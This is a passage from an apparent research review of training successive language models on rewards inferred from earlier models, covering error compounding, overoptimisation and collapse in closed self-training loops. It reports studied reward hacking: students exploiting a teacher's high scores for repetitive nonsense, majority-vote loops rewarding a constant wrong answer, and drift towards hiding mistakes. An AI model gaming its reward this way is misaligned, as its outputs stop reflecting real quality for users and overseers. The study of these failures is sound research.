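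| Accumulated error | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Error relative to signal | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| Probability of the careful answer | 53% | 71% | 97% |

At a scale of 0.8, the accumulated error never exceeds 0.5, because each generation also shrinks the earlier errors. But the signal keeps shrinking towards zero, and in the sixth generation the error overtakes it, making the careless answer more likely. At a scale of 1, the signal stays the same while the error grows steadily, overtaking it in the fourteenth generation. At 1.25, the error grows without limit but never exceeds 29% of the signal.

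The relative error matters when the signal and the error push a choice in opposite directions, and the absolute error matters when the teacher's training did not affect the choice. If an error makes flattery more likely on a topic where the first teacher had no preference, no signal offsets it. After ten generations, the error multiplies the odds of flattery by 1.6 at a scale of 0.8, by 2.7 at a scale of 1, and by 28 at a scale of 1.25.

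Unlike new errors, flaws that the first teacher already had grow or shrink at the same rate as the signal, so amplification never makes them smaller relative to it. The scale determines which errors matter most. At a scale of 1.25, an error from the first generation has more than doubled by the fifth, so developers should check the early models most carefully. At 0.8, that error has shrunk by more than half, and the most recent errors dominate.

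This toy model has only two possible answers and assumes that training always reaches the exact optimum. In a real network, changing one answer also changes others. The model also assumes that b is the same at every scale, which favours higher scales. A strongly scaled reward can push the successor towards text on which the reward is unreliable, creating larger errors. If b were four times as large at 1.25 as at 0.8, the relative error after five generations would be slightly larger at 1.25.

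### Scaling the reward above 1 in practice

Yang and colleagues tested seven scales from 0 to 1.5. They trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by reinforcement learning, one on mathematics and one on code, then distilled each copy back into the original model. Between 0 and 1, the student's accuracy and the length of its answers rose steadily from the original model's level to the teacher's, as the formula predicts. At 1.25, which they call reward extrapolation, the student beat its teacher:

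| Average accuracy | Original model | Teacher | Student, λ = 1 | Student, λ = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 15.4% | 46.0% | 46.5% | 48.0% |
| Code | 52.4% | 61.2% | 60.8% | 62.1% |

One possible explanation is that the teacher had stopped training too early. To check, Yang and colleagues gave the mathematics teacher another 100 steps of reinforcement learning, twice the 50 that the student at 1.25 had needed. This raised the teacher's score only to 46.9%. With teachers trained for 1,200 steps, the student's advantage shrank from 2.0 points to 0.3 in mathematics but rose from 0.9 to 1.2 in code.

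At a scale of 1.5, training could become unstable and accuracy fell. Two generations at 1.25 have the same target as one generation at 1.56, so a chain may have the same problems by its second generation. Some of the instability may come from noise that smaller steps would reduce, so the chain might last somewhat longer than this comparison suggests. Answers also kept getting longer as the scale rose, and Yang and colleagues suspect that a bias in the log-ratio itself is the cause. Such a bias would recur in every generation, like the error b.

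The choice of reference model also matters once the scale differs from 1. Yang and colleagues distilled a 4-billion-parameter teacher into a 1.7-billion-parameter student, and got better results when they measured the log-ratio from the teacher's own checkpoint before reinforcement learning than from the student's starting point. A log-ratio measured from the student's starting point mixes the effects of the teacher's reinforcement learning with every other difference between the two models, and a scale above 1 amplifies both.

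The gains at 1.25 may not be typical. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination*, ran the same method at the same scale on four other pairs of models, and the student scored below its teacher on all four. Their own method extrapolates the network's internal activations instead of its output probabilities, and its students matched or slightly beat their teachers. But one student moved 1.69 times as far as its teacher along the direction of the teacher's training, although the target was 1.25. The chain formula does not apply directly here, because activations are not log-odds, but a developer still cannot assume that a successor will move only as far as the chosen scale.

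### A loop that extrapolates from itself

The closest test of repeated extrapolation takes place within a single training run. *RISE* (Li, Yavuz and Joty, 2026) repeatedly builds a teacher from the model's own recent progress. In each round, the model first trains on problems with checkable answers. The researchers then compare it with an anchor, a trailing version of the model, and extend the difference by a factor of up to 1.2 to construct a better, imaginary model as the teacher. The real model distils from this teacher, and the anchor moves before the next round.

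When correct answers guided the loop, models trained with it scored higher than those trained with reinforcement learning alone. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 62.7% on six mathematics benchmarks with the loop and 60.0% without it. A 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 50.2% and 45.4%, respectively.

The researchers then removed the training on checkable answers, so the model could extrapolate only from changes made by its own distillation. The model collapsed within 60 steps. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, fell to 2.4%, and its answers grew from about 2,000 tokens to the 8,000-token limit. Each round amplified the previous round's change, whether or not it was an improvement.

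We can see how this might happen in a simplified version of the loop. Suppose the model reaches its target every round, and the anchor then closes a fraction η of the gap between itself and the model. If the extrapolation factor is β, each round multiplies the gap by β(1 − η). For Qwen models, the starting factor was 1.2 and the anchor closed a tenth of the gap, so the gap would grow by 8% per round. It would grow by 20% if the anchor never moved. If the anchor caught up completely, there would be no gap left to extrapolate, and any new movement would have to come from another source, such as correct answers.

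The real loop is less regular because its extrapolation factor falls during training and one round of distillation may not reach the target. Its rounds are also much smaller than full generations of models. But the collapse is direct evidence that repeated amplification in a closed loop can quickly destroy a model.

The best anchor speed varied between models. The smaller Qwen model scored 50.2% with the slow anchor and 46.2% with a fast one that caught up every round. OLMo3-7B, from another model family, scored 50.1% with the slow anchor and 56.4% with the fast one. Li, Yavuz and Joty suggest that averaging over several rounds helps when each update is noisy, but leaves the direction out of date when updates are already reliable.

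They also found that extrapolation becomes riskier as a model moves further from its starting point. They saved checkpoints of the 1.7-billion-parameter model during ordinary reinforcement learning and scaled up each one's total change in weights. After 50 steps, doubling the change raised the AIME 2024 score by 7.3 points. After 100 steps, doubling it lowered the score by 15 points, and by step 200 even a factor of 1.5 lowered it by 7.7 points. A chain with a constant scale above 1 moves further from the reference every generation, so a scale that was safe for the first successor may be too high for the third. This is why RISE reduces its factor towards 1 over time.

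### Drift towards the learners' own biases

Keeping the scale low avoids this runaway growth, but research on language change shows that caution can also cause drift. In iterated learning, each learner studies examples produced by the previous learner, then produces examples for the next. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analyses what happens when every learner uses Bayes' rule. Each learner starts with a prior, the probability it gives each hypothesis before seeing any examples. It uses the examples to update the prior to a posterior, then picks a hypothesis at random according to the posterior probabilities.

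Griffiths and Kalish proved that the learners' hypotheses eventually follow the prior, whatever the first learner saw. The main condition is that no hypothesis is a trap that learners can enter but never leave. To see why the prior is the resting point, suppose that one generation's hypotheses h already follow it. The probability of producing examples e is then P(e) = Σ P(e|h)P(h), which is just what a learner with that prior expects. Averaging the next learner's posterior over those examples gives

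Σ P(h′|e) · P(e) = P(h′)

so the next generation follows the prior as well.

In an invented example, every learner considers two hypotheses, that an assistant should admit its mistakes or that it should hide them, and gives the first a prior probability of 30%. The first model does admit its mistakes. Each learner sees one piece of evidence, which correctly indicates the previous model's behaviour 90% of the time. The chance that a model admits its mistakes falls to 72% after one generation, 55% after two and 35% after five, and it settles at 30%. If the evidence is right 99% of the time, the chance falls more slowly, to 85% after five generations and 36% after fifty, but it still settles at 30%.

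The outcome changes if each learner picks the most probable hypothesis instead of sampling one. Griffiths and Kalish showed that the outcome then depends on both the prior and the amount of information passed on. In the same example, evidence that is right 90% of the time overrides the prior, and the chain settles at 50%. With evidence that is right only 60% of the time, the first learner chooses hiding regardless of the evidence, and so does every later one.

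KL-penalised training has the same mathematical form as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the likelihood. The KL penalty protects a single successor from overoptimisation, but over many generations it can cause drift by repeatedly pulling models back towards the reference model's habits.

Whether this happens depends on how the developer infers the reward. A log-ratio divides out the reference model's preferences before training multiplies them back in, so at a scale of 1 they count only once. A reward based on the teacher's log-probability alone still contains those preferences, so training counts them again. In the painkiller example, the reference model favoured the unsafe answer by 4 to 1, and alignment training had reduced this to 1.5 to 1. If a successor trains on the teacher's log-probability with an equally weighted KL penalty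 anchored to the reference, the two sets of odds multiply to 6 to 1, which is worse than before alignment training. The next generation reaches 24 to 1.

Drift to the prior is avoidable in principle. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) shows that when learners choose from a discrete set of languages, a slight, steady increase in the length of each training session is enough to preserve what the first learner knew. For example, if the chance of mislearning in generation n is at most 10% divided by n², the chances add up to less than 17%, even over an endless chain. For inferred rewards, the equivalent would be collecting more of the teacher's behaviour in each generation than in the last. Like keeping old data, that would help with random errors more than with systematic ones.

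### Iterated learning in language models

Real networks are not ideal Bayesian learners. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) warns that ignoring this difference can turn iterated learning into model collapse. Experiments have still found the predicted drift towards existing biases.

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, prove that if each model acts on its most probable hypothesis, the chain settles on a single peak of the prior instead of reproducing the whole distribution. A slight initial preference for one acceptable style over another can therefore make the second disappear.

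In one experiment, models invented acronyms, and each round's output served as examples for the next. Models tend to prefer common words. In one condition, only 4 of the 20 starting acronyms were common words, but by the end of the chain about 94% were. When a filter passed on only the uncommon ones, the final share of common words was 25%. These models learned from examples in their prompts, with no change to their weights.

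A third experiment changed the weights and is closer to reward training. Ren and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B repeatedly on its own answers, with another language model choosing the more helpful ones. The answers kept getting longer as they improved. Telling the judge to prefer concise answers slowed the growth and kept helpfulness high, but too strong an instruction made the answers less helpful. The researchers could correct this bias because they already knew about it. The judge also evaluated the answers afresh every round, whereas a reward inferred from the latest model would have included that model's growing tendency to write long answers.

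Starting over in each generation does not prevent a decline, as in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiments. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tuned the original Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B models afresh in each of ten generations, using 50,000 passages generated by the previous generation's model. One measure, of how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures, rose to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth.

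The early rise might have come from removing irregularities in the original human text. To test this, Guo and colleagues repeated the experiment with artificial text that was already highly regular. The measure still rose slightly, from 0.52 to 0.54, before falling to 0.33. They attribute the pattern to a pressure towards simple, easily learned language, which first creates useful structure and later removes distinctions that readers need.

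Filtering could stop the decline, but only if it selected passages by useful criteria. Keeping a random 70% of the passages did not preserve the structure, but keeping the best 70% did when a larger model chose them by testing whether readers could answer questions about a passage, whether its claims were consistent and whether a summary kept its meaning.

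## Whether the successor goes where the inferred reward cannot be trusted

A well-chosen reward scale helps only if the reward's scores are reliable for the text the successor writes. A developer infers the reward from what the teacher does, but the successor writes different text. If some of that text scores higher than it deserves, training makes it more common. The case that distortions compound is much stronger if this happens in most generations than if a KL penalty usually prevents it.

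### How overoptimisation unfolds

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reported the first careful measurements of overoptimisation. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so Gao and his colleagues treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true standard of quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and used the large one to measure the true quality of the language model's answers.

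The smaller reward model's score kept rising, but true quality rose, peaked and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gain in true quality followed

R = d · (α − β · log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β depend on the reward model. Setting the slope to zero gives the peak. Dividing by the values at the peak removes α and β, so the curve always has the same shape:

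share of the peak gain = u · (1 − log u)

Here u is d divided by its value at the peak. At a quarter of the peak's KL divergence (u = 0.5), the model already has 85% of the peak gain. At four times the peak's divergence it has 61%, and beyond about 7.4 times the model is worse than when it started. Stopping somewhat early therefore loses much less of the gain than going much too far.

Simple random noise does not explain the decline. Suppose the reward equals true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves. Optimisation then selects lucky answers as well as good ones, and the share of the apparent gain that is real is

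variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, half of the gain in reward is a gain in true quality. True quality still rises whenever the reward does, but more slowly. It can fall only if the errors behave differently, for example by growing as answers become more unusual. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), attributes the fall to errors of this kind. Early in training, a high score usually goes with real quality. Strong optimisation then moves the model towards text that was rare in the reward model's training data, where surface features such as length or an authoritative tone largely determine the score.

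Gao and colleagues found that models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger one did not overoptimise sooner. This is reassuring for developers whose successors are larger than their teachers. A KL penalty limited how far a model moved, but at any given distance the answers were no better than without the penalty, so it worked much like stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that the penalty result may depend on their training settings.

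Methods that train no separate reward model, such as Direct Preference Optimization, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted Gao and colleagues' curve to results from these methods, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality. The curve fitted well, with half the error of a simple quadratic. Correcting the training objective for answer length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

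How far a model can safely go depends on how much evidence lies behind the reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain in true quality is roughly proportional to

√( min( log M, K ) )

where M is the number of preference comparisons behind the reward and K is the KL divergence from the starting model. Once K passes log M, further optimisation brings no more gain and risks doing harm.

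If the quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of n answers is on average about σ · √(2 log n) better than a typical one. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so the gain from them can't exceed the gain from picking the best of those answers. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, from 6.9 to 13.8, which raises the achievable gain by 41%. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

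Aouad and colleagues' upper limit holds however a developer uses the comparisons. It should therefore apply to a closed loop of inferred rewards, because more generations add optimisation but no comparisons. This is an inference, as their experiments did not include a chain of models. The theory also assumes that the starting model has no information about the reward, whereas a pretrained successor already contains a good deal of information about what people like.

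### Log-ratio rewards on unfamiliar text

A log-ratio reward has a safeguard that an ordinary reward model lacks. When the reward scale is 1 and the anchor is the reference model, the best policy is the teacher, so perfect training could not overshoot it. Real training has no such guarantee, because the successor often starts from a different model and developers commonly reward each token only for its immediate score, ignoring its effect on later text.

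The log-ratio is also least reliable where both models give a token very little probability. Suppose reward training raised one token's probability from 0.5% to 50%, which gives a log-ratio of 4.6. Another token with a probability of one in a billion under the reference model and one in ten million under the teacher gets the same score, although such a tiny difference may be an accident of training. Computing the log-ratio exactly avoids sampling error on rare answers, but it doesn't remove any accidental differences between the models.

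Feng and colleagues ran into this problem in experiments that otherwise succeeded. Their weaker teacher's log-ratio improved both the 7-billion-parameter student described earlier and Qwen3-4B, which also started out better than the teacher. Qwen3-4B's AIME 2024 score rose from 72.5% to 77.6%. The Qwen students improved even though their most likely tokens continued to differ considerably from the teacher's, so a successor can write differently from its teacher and still get useful scores.

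Feng and colleagues tried several fixed strengths for the KL penalty and found that the best one differed between pairs of models. Too weak a penalty could let a student drift into text that was improbable under both the teacher and its reference model, while too strong a penalty kept it from following the log-ratio at all. A higher inferred reward went with better test results in some runs and worse ones in others, so a developer cannot use the inferred reward to decide when to stop training.

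They solve this by treating a high average reward as a warning. The program strengthens the penalty by 1% if the average is positive and weakens it by 1% if the average is negative, within fixed limits. The average reward then settles near zero, where the log-ratio can still rank one token above another without pushing the student steadily in one direction.

Longer training answers also made results worse. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B for 40 steps on answers of up to about 2,000 or 6,000 tokens. The 6,000-token version moved further in the direction of the teacher's training, but scored 45.6% on the AIME 2024 and 2025 problems, against 48.8% for the 2,000-token version. A plausible explanation is that the small teacher and its reference model had seen little text like the later parts of the student's answers, so their log-ratio there was large but unreliable. Cutting the answers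 short lost little, because the training also changed the student's writing far beyond the first 2,000 tokens.

In another experiment, they trained one student on two teachers' log-ratios in turn, for 300 steps each, and concluded that it could combine what the teachers had learned. This shows that a second inferred reward need not undo the first. However, both teachers had learned from problems with checkable answers. The second reward also came from another teacher, whereas in a chain it would come from the student itself and carry over anything that had gone wrong in the first stage.

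### A good teacher that rewards bad answers

Cui and colleagues compared the failed run described earlier with a successful one. In the successful run, the teacher was JustRL-1.5B, and the student was the model from which JustRL's developers had trained it. In the failed run, Qwen3-4B taught Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which had been through pretraining only. Both students trained for 100 rounds on mathematics problems, and the table shows how their answers changed on competition problems from 2024 to 2026:

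| | Correct | Reached the length limit | Severely repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful run: teacher | 39.3% | 13.8% | 0% |
| Successful run: student before | 20.9% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Successful run: student after | 37.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Failed run: teacher | 19.6% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Failed run: student before | 0.2% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Failed run: student after | 5.4% | 99.4% | 38.0% |

Some of the bad answers that the teacher scored highly were nonsense. One answer to a question about walking speed was a few stray characters followed by "T 10" repeated about 2,000 times. Such answers were rare before training, but the teacher ranked some of them in the top tenth of the student's answers.

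Cui and colleagues found the fault by sorting the untrained students' answers into ten groups according to the teacher's score. In the successful run, higher-scoring groups contained more correct answers, and the answers in them were closer to the teacher's average length. In the failed run, even the highest-scoring group was almost never correct, and answers became longer and more repetitive as scores rose. Larger teachers, with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters, produced a similar pattern.

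The failure did not show in the training curves, where the loss settled as smoothly as it did in the successful run. The failed student learned its teacher's preferences very well. By the end of training, it distinguished the teacher's favourite answers from its least favourite far more sharply than the successful student did. Accuracy also rose slightly, so a developer watching only accuracy and the loss might have thought training was going well.

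Cui and colleagues do not establish why the teacher scored repetition so highly, but a likely reason is that repetition is easy to predict. After "T 10" has appeared a hundred times, almost any language model gives it a high probability of appearing again. Cui and colleagues ranked answers by the teacher's log-probability minus the student's, averaged over all the tokens. This difference is close to zero on highly predictable text, because the two models assign similar probabilities. On ordinary text it is usually negative, because the student often picks tokens that have a lower probability under the teacher than under the student.

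For example, suppose a sensible answer has 1,000 tokens with an average score of −0.3. A repetitive answer begins with 100 tokens that score −4 each and continues with 8,000 tokens that score −0.01 each. Its total is −480, worse than the sensible answer's −300, but its average is only −0.06. A method that compares averages would rank the repetitive answer higher, even though the teacher is much less likely to generate it.

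Cui and colleagues tested two remedies without changing the teacher. The first, masking, excluded answers that reached the length limit from the student's updates. Average accuracy over four sets of competition problems rose 3.08 points, from 10.16% to 13.24%, although only about a tenth of the answers still contributed to training. The student began to go wrong in the same way as before, then recovered. The gain was 0.51 points with the 8-billion-parameter teacher and 2.58 with the 30-billion-parameter one.

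The other remedy, called warm-up, started training from a student that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning. This student rarely wrote the bad answers that the teacher favoured, so training had little to amplify. It reached 16.38% and never collapsed, although part of its advantage came from being a better model at the start.

Both remedies depended on knowing something about the fault. Masking worked because the bad answers usually reached the length limit, which a program can detect. If a teacher gave its highest scores to flattering answers of normal length, masking by length would leave them in the training data. Warm-up can address more kinds of fault, but only if the fine-tuning data comes from a source without the fault.

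The successful runs also show that much depends on what the successor already does. Students solved familiar problems more often after training, but when Cui and colleagues sampled the original student more heavily and checked the answers by hand, they found no problem that a student could solve only after training. This suggests that training mostly changes how often a successor uses behaviours it already has, though it does not prove that distillation teaches nothing new, because the search for solutions was less thorough for the trained student. The same teacher could therefore be safe for one successor and harmful for another that behaves differently.

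Cui and colleagues' reward had no reference model. A log-ratio between the teacher and a reference model might avoid this particular fault. If both models assign high probability to "T 10" continuing, its score is near zero, while good reasoning can score well above zero. Later experiments with the same pair of Qwen models give this idea some support.

### Limiting how far the reward can push

Scaling a reward by a factor above 1 amplifies all of it, including its errors. Two methods from 2026 try to keep the benefits and limit the errors by controlling the scaling separately for each token or position.

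*REOPD* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives each of the student's tokens the ordinary push towards the teacher, but adds an extra push beyond the teacher only where the two models already nearly agree. A token receives roughly half of the extra push if the teacher gives it a probability about 10% higher than the student does, and almost none if the teacher's probability is 65% higher. A separate control sets the overall strength for each batch, and the reward scale always stays between 1 and 2.

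With one teacher for each subject, a 4-billion-parameter student trained with the method reached 47.7% on mathematics and 63.5% on code. A fixed scale of 1.25 gave 47.5% and 61.7%, and matching the teacher gave 46.3% and 62.6%. These gains are small, and a well-chosen fixed scale did about as well. But the best fixed scale was 1.25 for mathematics and 1.5 for code, and going beyond the best value could lower accuracy, so the new method saves a developer from having to search for the right scale each time.

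The control for individual tokens was essential. Without it, the mathematics score fell by 4.27 points to 43.4%, which is lower than the score from matching the teacher. Removing the upper limit on the overall strength lowered the score by only half a point. By the end of training, the average scale was above 1.8, so a large scale can be safe if it isn't applied to the tokens on which the models disagree.

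Fang, Wang and Pei (2026), in *D²-OPD*, prove why averages are a poor guide to safety. Suppose that at some point in an answer, the teacher gives a group of nonsensical tokens a combined probability of one in a million. The reward overrates these tokens by 13.8 and is correct about everything else. Measured on the teacher's own choices, the average squared error is

0.000001 × 13.8² ≈ 0.0002

which looks negligible. But the successor's target multiplies the odds of these tokens by exp(13.8), or about a million, so they receive half of the total probability. Fang and colleagues show that the average error can be as small as we like while the damage stays the same. A reward can therefore be almost perfect on text the teacher would write and still send the successor somewhere else entirely.

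Their remedy is a hard limit on the KL divergence between the teacher's next-token probabilities and the successor's target, applied at every position. If the limit is ε, and the teacher gives a group of tokens a total probability of ρ, the target can give them at most

(ε + log 2) / log(1/ρ)

With ε = 1 and ρ at one in a million, this is about 12%, however large the error in the reward. The method also chooses the direction of the push by combining how the teacher changed during its own training with how the teacher differs from the student's starting point. It gives more weight to the smaller difference.

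Fang and colleagues compared several methods on three teacher–student pairs from the Qwen3 family. The middle column of the table uses the pair from Cui and colleagues' failed run. The scores are average percentages on three sets of competition mathematics problems:

| | 8B teacher, 4B student | 4B teacher, 1.7B student | 30B teacher, 8B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 19.6 | 4.8 | 27.4 |
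| Matching the teacher | 27.6 | 14.2 | 38.9 |
| Log-ratio scaled by 1.25 | 32.1 | 20.0 | 33.8 |
| Feng and colleagues' method | 34.1 | 18.3 | 44.5 |
| Fang and colleagues' method | 47.2 | 22.3 | 46.3 |
| Teacher | 77.8 | 34.7 | 78.4 |

For the pair that had failed, using a log-ratio scored four to six points higher than matching the teacher. With the largest teacher, scaling the log-ratio by 1.25 did worse than matching the teacher. No earlier checkpoint of that teacher was available, so the log-ratio had to use the student's starting point as its reference model, which is riskier at a scale above 1. The scaled log-ratio also tended to produce much longer answers, while the answers from Fang and colleagues' method stayed relatively short.

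Removing the hard limit lowered the score for the first pair from 47.2% to 43.3%, and removing the push beyond the teacher lowered it to 34.2%. The limit therefore helped, but less than the push did. For the third pair, loosening the limit from 1 to 16 raised the score from 43.2% to 48.5%, so a tighter limit is not always better. Each figure comes from a single training run, and all three students remained well below their teachers.

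Neither method detects whether the teacher is right. Sun and colleagues note that theirs cannot detect a mistake that the teacher and student share. In a chain, successors are likely to agree with their teachers more than unrelated models do, particularly about inherited mistakes. The method would then apply the full extra push to those mistakes.

### What a single failure could do to a chain

Each of these experiments covers one generation, or a few stages with separately trained teachers. None uses a successor that has exploited a faulty reward as the next teacher, so any claim about what would happen then is an inference.

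In the failed run, the first teacher scored repetitive answers highly but did not write them. The successor does write them, so a reward inferred from its behaviour would include the fault directly. The share of its answers that reached the length limit rose from 4.1% to 99.4%, which multiplies the odds by nearly 3,900. If a log-ratio between the two versions of this model passed on the whole change, repetition would be among the behaviours the next reward favoured most, and a new model that reached the limit in 1% of its answers would come to do so in about 98%.

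No developer would knowingly choose such a broken model as a teacher. A milder fault is more dangerous because the model could still seem usable. For instance, if a successor learned to sound slightly too certain on difficult questions, its answers might seem better. Wang and colleagues suggest that when models and their evaluators adapt to each other, they often end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them. This is especially easy in a chain, because each model becomes the source of the next evaluator.

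The process could stop if a new successor never produces the text on which the old reward fails, because training cannot amplify text that never appears. A successor from the same family as its teacher may also write text that the teacher scores reliably, as in Cui and colleagues' successful run. This protection weakens when a developer starts each generation from a new and more capable model, because each teacher then has to score text unlike anything it would write. Feng and colleagues found that training can still work in this case, but only with a suitable KL penalty for each pair of teacher and successor.

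Limits that protect one generation may not protect a chain. Suppose the first teacher gives a harmful token a probability of one in a million, and the reward overrates that token in every generation. If each successor reaches its target, Fang and colleagues' limit with ε = 1 allows the probability to rise to about 10% in the first generation, 68% in the second and 100% in the third. This is the worst case, but it is possible because the limit is measured from the latest teacher and so moves with the chain. A limit measured from the first teacher would stay fixed but would also restrict useful changes.

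While the changes are small, a reward scale of 1.25 increases d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, by about a quarter in each generation. If the first teacher were halfway to the peak of Gao and colleagues' curve, where overoptimisation begins, the fourth successor would be past it. Nobody has measured such a curve for a chain, and inferring a new reward in each generation could move the peak in either direction.

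A developer can look for this kind of fault before training begins. Cui and colleagues needed only a sample of the untrained student's answers and the teacher's scores for them. In their failed run, reading the highest-scoring answers would have shown that something was wrong. For subtler faults, the check works only if a person or a reliable program can tell that the high-scoring answers are bad.

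## Whether outside evidence enters each generation

Someone or something outside the chain has to recognise a bad answer before a developer can correct the reward that led to it. Several groups have run training loops for more than one round, some with fresh outside evidence in each round and some with little or none. Their results suggest that repetition does limited harm while new evidence keeps arriving, but that loops without it tend to stall or collapse.

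### Repeating a log-ratio reward

In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) came closest to running a chain of inferred rewards. Their method, DICE, starts from a model already trained with Direct Preference Optimization. In each round, the latest model writes 16 answers to each prompt. Each answer's score is the log-ratio of its probabilities under that model and the previous one. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt form a preference pair. The model then trains on these pairs, with its current version as the anchor.

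Under the earlier formula for a moving anchor, such a loop should keep shifting the model in the same direction. If every round reached the exact optimum at a reward scale of 1, each would multiply the odds by the same factor, so odds of 4 to 1 would become 16 to 1 and then 64 to 1. Real rounds are less regular, partly because a preference pair records which answer scored higher but not by how much.

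Chen and colleagues ran two rounds on Zephyr-7B and on a version of Llama 3 8B. The table shows how often a GPT-4 Turbo judge preferred each model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's own, after a correction for length. Zephyr started at 12.7% and Llama at 18.2%.

| Source of the preference pairs | Zephyr, round 1 | Zephyr, round 2 | Llama, round 1 | Llama, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio reward, mixed with the original preference data | 19.0 | 20.7 | 25.1 | 27.6 |
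| The model's own written verdicts | 15.4 | 14.1 | 20.3 | 21.8 |
| The original preference data only | 13.4 | 5.0 | 20.2 | 21.0 |

With the log-ratio reward, Zephyr gained 6.3 points in the first round and 1.7 in the second, while Llama gained 6.9 and 2.5. Chen and colleagues saw no further improvement beyond three rounds. These gains are probably slightly inflated, because the researchers chose one training setting by its score on the same benchmark.

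In its best version, DICE took half of its training pairs from the preference data behind the original model, so it was not a fully closed loop. Over two rounds, this mixture beat using only new pairs or only old ones. In Zephyr's first round, the old data made almost no difference (19.0% with it and 18.9% without), so any larger benefit must have come in the second round.

A correction for length mattered much more. Without it, the highest-scoring answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the lowest-scoring ones. The researchers subtracted a small penalty for each character, just large enough to remove most of this difference. In a first round with no old data, the penalty raised Zephyr's score from 13.3% to 18.9%. The uncorrected reward had achieved almost nothing by this measure. The correction was also a form of outside evidence, since it came from the developers' knowledge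 that longer answers are not necessarily better.

Training again on only the old labels worked worse than training on new ones. Zephyr's score fell to 5.0% after a second round on the original data, far below its starting score, although Llama's rose slightly. Chen and colleagues suspect overfitting and stale data, meaning that the labels are for answers unlike those the model now writes.

The log-ratio rated the model's own answers fairly well. It agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of 500 pairs, while a separate reward model trained on the same data agreed on 62.4%. This is more encouraging than Razin and colleagues' tests, where log-ratio rewards did worse than separate reward models on new chat answers. But the log-ratio still disagreed with an outside judge on about three pairs in ten, so an error could easily recur.

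Zephyr's performance fell in the second round when it graded its own answers in words. The best-known experiment of that kind, *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), found that both instruction following and grading improved over successive rounds. It covered only three rounds in one setting and included no safety evaluation, so its evidence of early gains doesn't show what would happen over more rounds.

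### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Closed loops are easier to study in mathematics, because researchers can keep the correct answers out of training and use them only to measure the result. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes a simple loop in which the model answers each problem several times, the most common answer counts as correct, and reinforcement learning rewards the attempts that reached it.

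The majority answer can change as the model changes, so each training step uses a new reward inferred from the latest model. Because a step is far smaller than a generation, these experiments can show how a closed loop fails, but not how many generations a chain would last.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) calculated in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that full training on one round of votes multiplies the odds of the majority answer by exp(1/β), where β is the weight of a KL penalty anchored to the current model. These increases compound from round to round, as in Ferbach and colleagues' selection loop, whether the answer is right or wrong.

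He and colleagues tested the loop on Qwen3-1.7B-Base with about 17,000 mathematics problems. Training on majority votes at first matched or beat training on the correct answers, but later the model agreed with itself more and more while its accuracy fell. They tried five rewards based on agreement or confidence and tuned four training settings, but performance eventually declined under nearly every combination. Even the most stable settings they found led to collapse after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also reports sharp declines under majority voting in three Qwen models.

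How the models collapsed depended on the reward. With majority voting, they degraded slowly. Rewarding the probability of a whole answer produced very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding average confidence per token produced repetition, as in Cui and colleagues' failed run.

The early gains came mostly from making the model more consistently give the answers it already favoured. In one test, He and colleagues trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, and its preferred answer changed between right and wrong on only three of them. In another, they trained it on the majority answers to 32 problems, nearly all of which were wrong, and its scores on two sets of competition problems still improved. An early gain, including one in the first round of DICE, is therefore weak evidence that the reward is right.

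In the extreme case, a model gives the same answer to every question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model after 846 steps of majority-vote training. The model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, but gave its final answer as 0. It also answered 0 to a question about the speed of a wheel. It earned the full reward both times because all its attempts agreed.

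More training problems make this kind of collapse more likely. In 600-step training runs by He and colleagues, the model stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. Ding (2026) suggests in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* that this happens because some of a network's parameters mainly affect one problem, while others affect all of them, for instance by making a particular number more likely as an answer.

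With N problems, each problem's own parameters receive 1/N of the training signal, so the model takes longer to settle on separate answers as N grows. The shared parameters collect the signal from every problem, and their speed does not depend on N. While the model is undecided, any small shared bias reinforces itself, so a larger N gives the bias more time to grow. In Ding's simplified model, collapse begins when the number of problems exceeds about

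log(1/δ) / (s² · G)

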